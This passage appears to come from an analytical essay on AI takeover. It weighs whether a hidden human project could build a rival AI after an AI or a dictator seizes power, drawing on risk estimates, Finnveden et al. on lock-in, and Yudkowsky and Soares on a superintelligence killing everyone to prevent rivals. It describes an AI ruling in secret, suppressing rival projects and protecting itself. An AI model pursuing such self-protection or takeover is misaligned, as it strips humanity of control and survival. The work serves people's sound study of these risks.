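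An AI that needs human workers is the hardest case to judge, because its caution could matter as much as its ability. If it rules in secret, it cannot search every building without revealing that someone is searching, so its real risk multiplier might be closer to one than to four. But people who do not know about the AI will not start a project to rival it, and those who do know may have little time before robots replace them.

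Under Incumbent 3, a project started after the takeover would almost certainly fail. A reserve set up before the takeover might last longer, and most of the danger would come in the weeks when its owners ran the chips. At 30 times the risk, a project that spent five weeks adapting a model at the 10,000-H100e site would have about a 36% chance of finishing, provided that people had done the safety work beforehand and the incumbent had not already found the reserve in old records. If the project finished, it would still have to act against an opponent that owned nearly every machine.

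### Near-certain suppression or an early window

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let a dominant institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It could keep exact digital copies of its goals and use AI systems that would not rebel, age or forget. If they are right, an incumbent that had secured its position could last so long that even a small yearly chance of finding each hidden project would be enough to find nearly all of them. However, their argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested power, so it applies much less to the period when an incumbent is still gaining that power.

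Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, partly because living people could build another superintelligence that would be a real competitor. On this view, the AI would protect itself from a rival mainly by leaving nobody alive to build one, so a hidden project's chance of finishing hardly matters. Their conclusion assumes an AI so far ahead of people that it does not need their labour. It therefore applies to Incumbent 3 and to an Incumbent 2 about to become an Incumbent 3, but not to a human dictatorship.

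No work of similar length seems to defend the opposite view, that people would have a reasonable chance after a takeover, so the case for it has to draw on separate pieces of evidence. Governments with large intelligence services missed secret weapons programmes for years, and smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips past American controls. Stored weights are small, and adapting them takes weeks. An incumbent might also need years to combine old records, replace human agencies and install new sensors. This evidence supports the idea that a project could finish soon after the takeover if the incumbent still depends on people, but it doesn't show that a project could remain hidden for a decade.

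Both sides could be right, but about different years. They disagree most about how long an incumbent would take to move from the conditions in the table's first row to those in its last. If an AI could build a large robot workforce within a year, most projects would run out of time before they finished testing. If it took ten years, a group with stored chips and weights might have several chances to finish, though it would still need a way to use the model without being destroyed soon afterwards.
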